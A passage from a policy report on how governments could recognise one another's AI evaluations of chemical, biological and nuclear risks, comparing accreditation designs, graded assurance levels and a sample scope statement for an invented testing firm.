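A government could also skip accreditation and share its findings instead. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests pairing AI institutes with national security agencies. The institutes would use classified information to shape their evaluations, then turn the sensitive findings into guidance for other countries that doesn't reveal exploitable weaknesses.

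Declarations are quick and can cover any subject, including nuclear weapon design. But the receiving state learns only what the other government chose to say, without an independent check. CEPA notes that governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments any more than on companies' own claims.

Declarations are more useful as warnings than as reassurance. The same founder of the British institute can imagine warning China about a model that could help build a biological weapon. China could respond by examining the model more closely and would lose fairly little if the warning were wrong, whereas accepting a false assurance that the model was harmless could have far worse consequences. The arrangement could therefore include a duty to pass on warnings but give no formal weight to a government's unsupported statement that a model is safe.

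### An international body with its own cleared staff

The most ambitious design would create a body whose staff could enter the premises of any member's evaluators. Özcan and colleagues point to the OPCW and the small support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention as models for bringing scientific expertise into AI governance. They focus more on advice than on inspection, and cite the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which reviews developments in chemistry that could affect the Chemical Weapons Convention. No existing body checks whether member states' secret weapons knowledge is correct.

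A receiving state would get a judgement from people who did not all depend on one government. The staff could probably make that judgement for biology and much of chemistry if members granted export licences and trusted one another's vetting.

The design seems close to unworkable for nuclear tests. Even if a treaty met the American legal conditions for sharing weapon data, staff from countries without nuclear weapons would go home knowing which steps in bomb design are hardest. If the body hired only people from nuclear weapon states to avoid this, most member countries would again have to trust a few powerful ones.

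The table shows what a country like Brazil, outside any secret-sharing group, could get from each design.

| Design | Open biology test | Export-controlled chemistry test | Classified nuclear test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude CBRN | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Recognise what assessors witnessed | Full accreditation | Full accreditation if acceptable assessors have licences; otherwise general findings | General findings |
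| Secret-sharing group | Full accreditation, since the test is open anyway | The group's statement | A statement from one or two governments |
| Government declarations | One government's word | One government's word | One government's word |
| International body | The body's finding | The body's finding, with licences | Probably nothing |

Governments could combine these designs. For example, they could use the second as the general rule, form a secret-sharing group for tests it cannot cover, and require everyone to pass on warnings.

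### How far to rely on partial evidence

Whatever the design, a receiving state will often have good evidence about some parts of a test and none about others. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies, but these can be adapted to grade the evidence in assessments of evaluators.

At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and largely take the company's statements at face value. At level 2, they spend months and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by repeating some of the company's tests. They still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is deceiving them. At level 3, several auditors work over a period of years with access to everything, and an oversight body reads their full reports and can inspect the audit itself. Level 4 is designed to catch deliberate deception even by a very capable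 adversary, and could support an agreement between the United States and China. It would probably need government involvement, and may need security-cleared auditors from several countries.

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment.

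For accreditation, the level of assurance depends on who is relying on the evidence. If an American assessor with a security clearance spends months reading a nuclear test and regrading its answers, the US government has something like level 2 assurance, but Japan, which has only the assessor's statement, has something closer to level 1.

| What a foreign government has | Closest level | What it could reasonably do |
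|---|---|---|
| Sanitised files and a rehearsal | Level 1 for general competence; none for the questions | Ask for more before relying on the result |
| A signed statement from a cleared domestic assessor | Level 1 | Act on a warning; look for other support before accepting reassurance |
| A report from an acceptable foreign assessor who read randomly chosen questions and regraded answers | Level 2 | Accept the result for most purposes without repeating the test |
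| Several teams over years, with full reports open to a body it trusts | Level 3 | Rely on the result for high-stakes decisions |
| Continuous checks designed to catch a cheating state | Level 4 | Rely on the result in a treaty with a rival |

Secrecy blocks the move from level 1 to level 2, because that step requires direct evidence. More sanitised records would not help, since a government reading them would still have to take somebody's word for the quality of the questions. Level 3 is even harder to reach, because the oversight body would need to read the unredacted reports, and foreign peer evaluators cannot do that for a nuclear test.

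### A sample scope statement

An accreditation certificate could show these differences. The example below is for an invented American company, Patuxent Model Testing, which runs its own biology and chemistry tests and helps run a nuclear test at a government laboratory. The levels shown are those that apply to a foreign reader.

| Test | What assessors did | Status | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: 240 multiple-choice questions from published papers | Assessors from Japan and Brazil read every question and answer, and watched staff test one model from start to finish | Witnessed; accredited | 2 |
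| Chemistry: 50 written tasks graded by experts | Under an export licence, the same assessors read 20 tasks they had chosen at random and watched a reviewed recording of one session. They regraded 120 answers and came within one point of the original grade on 104 (87%, with a 95% interval of 79% to 92% if the answers are independent) | Witnessed, with the live session replaced by a recording; accredited | 2 |
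| Nuclear: 40 classified tasks graded by experts | A cleared American assessor from another laboratory read every task and found that 37 tested a real obstacle. The evaluator replaced the other three, and the assessor approved the replacements. Foreign assessors checked only the statistics, the model version and the record showing that the tasks did not change during the test | Vouched for by the cleared assessor; outside the recognition arrangement | 1 |
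| Radiological weapons; hacking | Nothing | Not assessed | None |
| Whether any model is safe to release | Nothing | Not assessed | None |

*Each entry expires after 12 months, or earlier if the evaluator replaces more than a fifth of the questions. Every test report must give the evaluator's level of access to the model and the number of days it had. Anyone who cites this accreditation in public must also list the subjects marked "vouched for" and "not assessed".*

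The expiry rule follows advice from Brundage and colleagues that audit findings should lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The figure of one fifth is arbitrary, and an accreditation body might choose a lower one for a short test, where a few bad questions could change the result.

The rule about citing the accreditation answers the strongest objection to exclusion. The developer in the earlier example could still advertise its accredited evaluator, but it would have to add that foreign assessors had not seen the nuclear test and that nobody had assessed the radiological one. An accreditation body can enforce this rule against the evaluator by threatening to suspend its accreditation. Enforcing it against developers is harder because they have no agreement with the accreditation body, so the evaluator would need to put the same condition in its contracts with them.

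The nuclear entry gives more detail than a government might like. An attacker would learn almost nothing from "37 of 40", but by reporting it the assessor makes a claim that a later assessor could contradict. If the United States would not release even that figure, the accreditation body should move the test to "not assessed".
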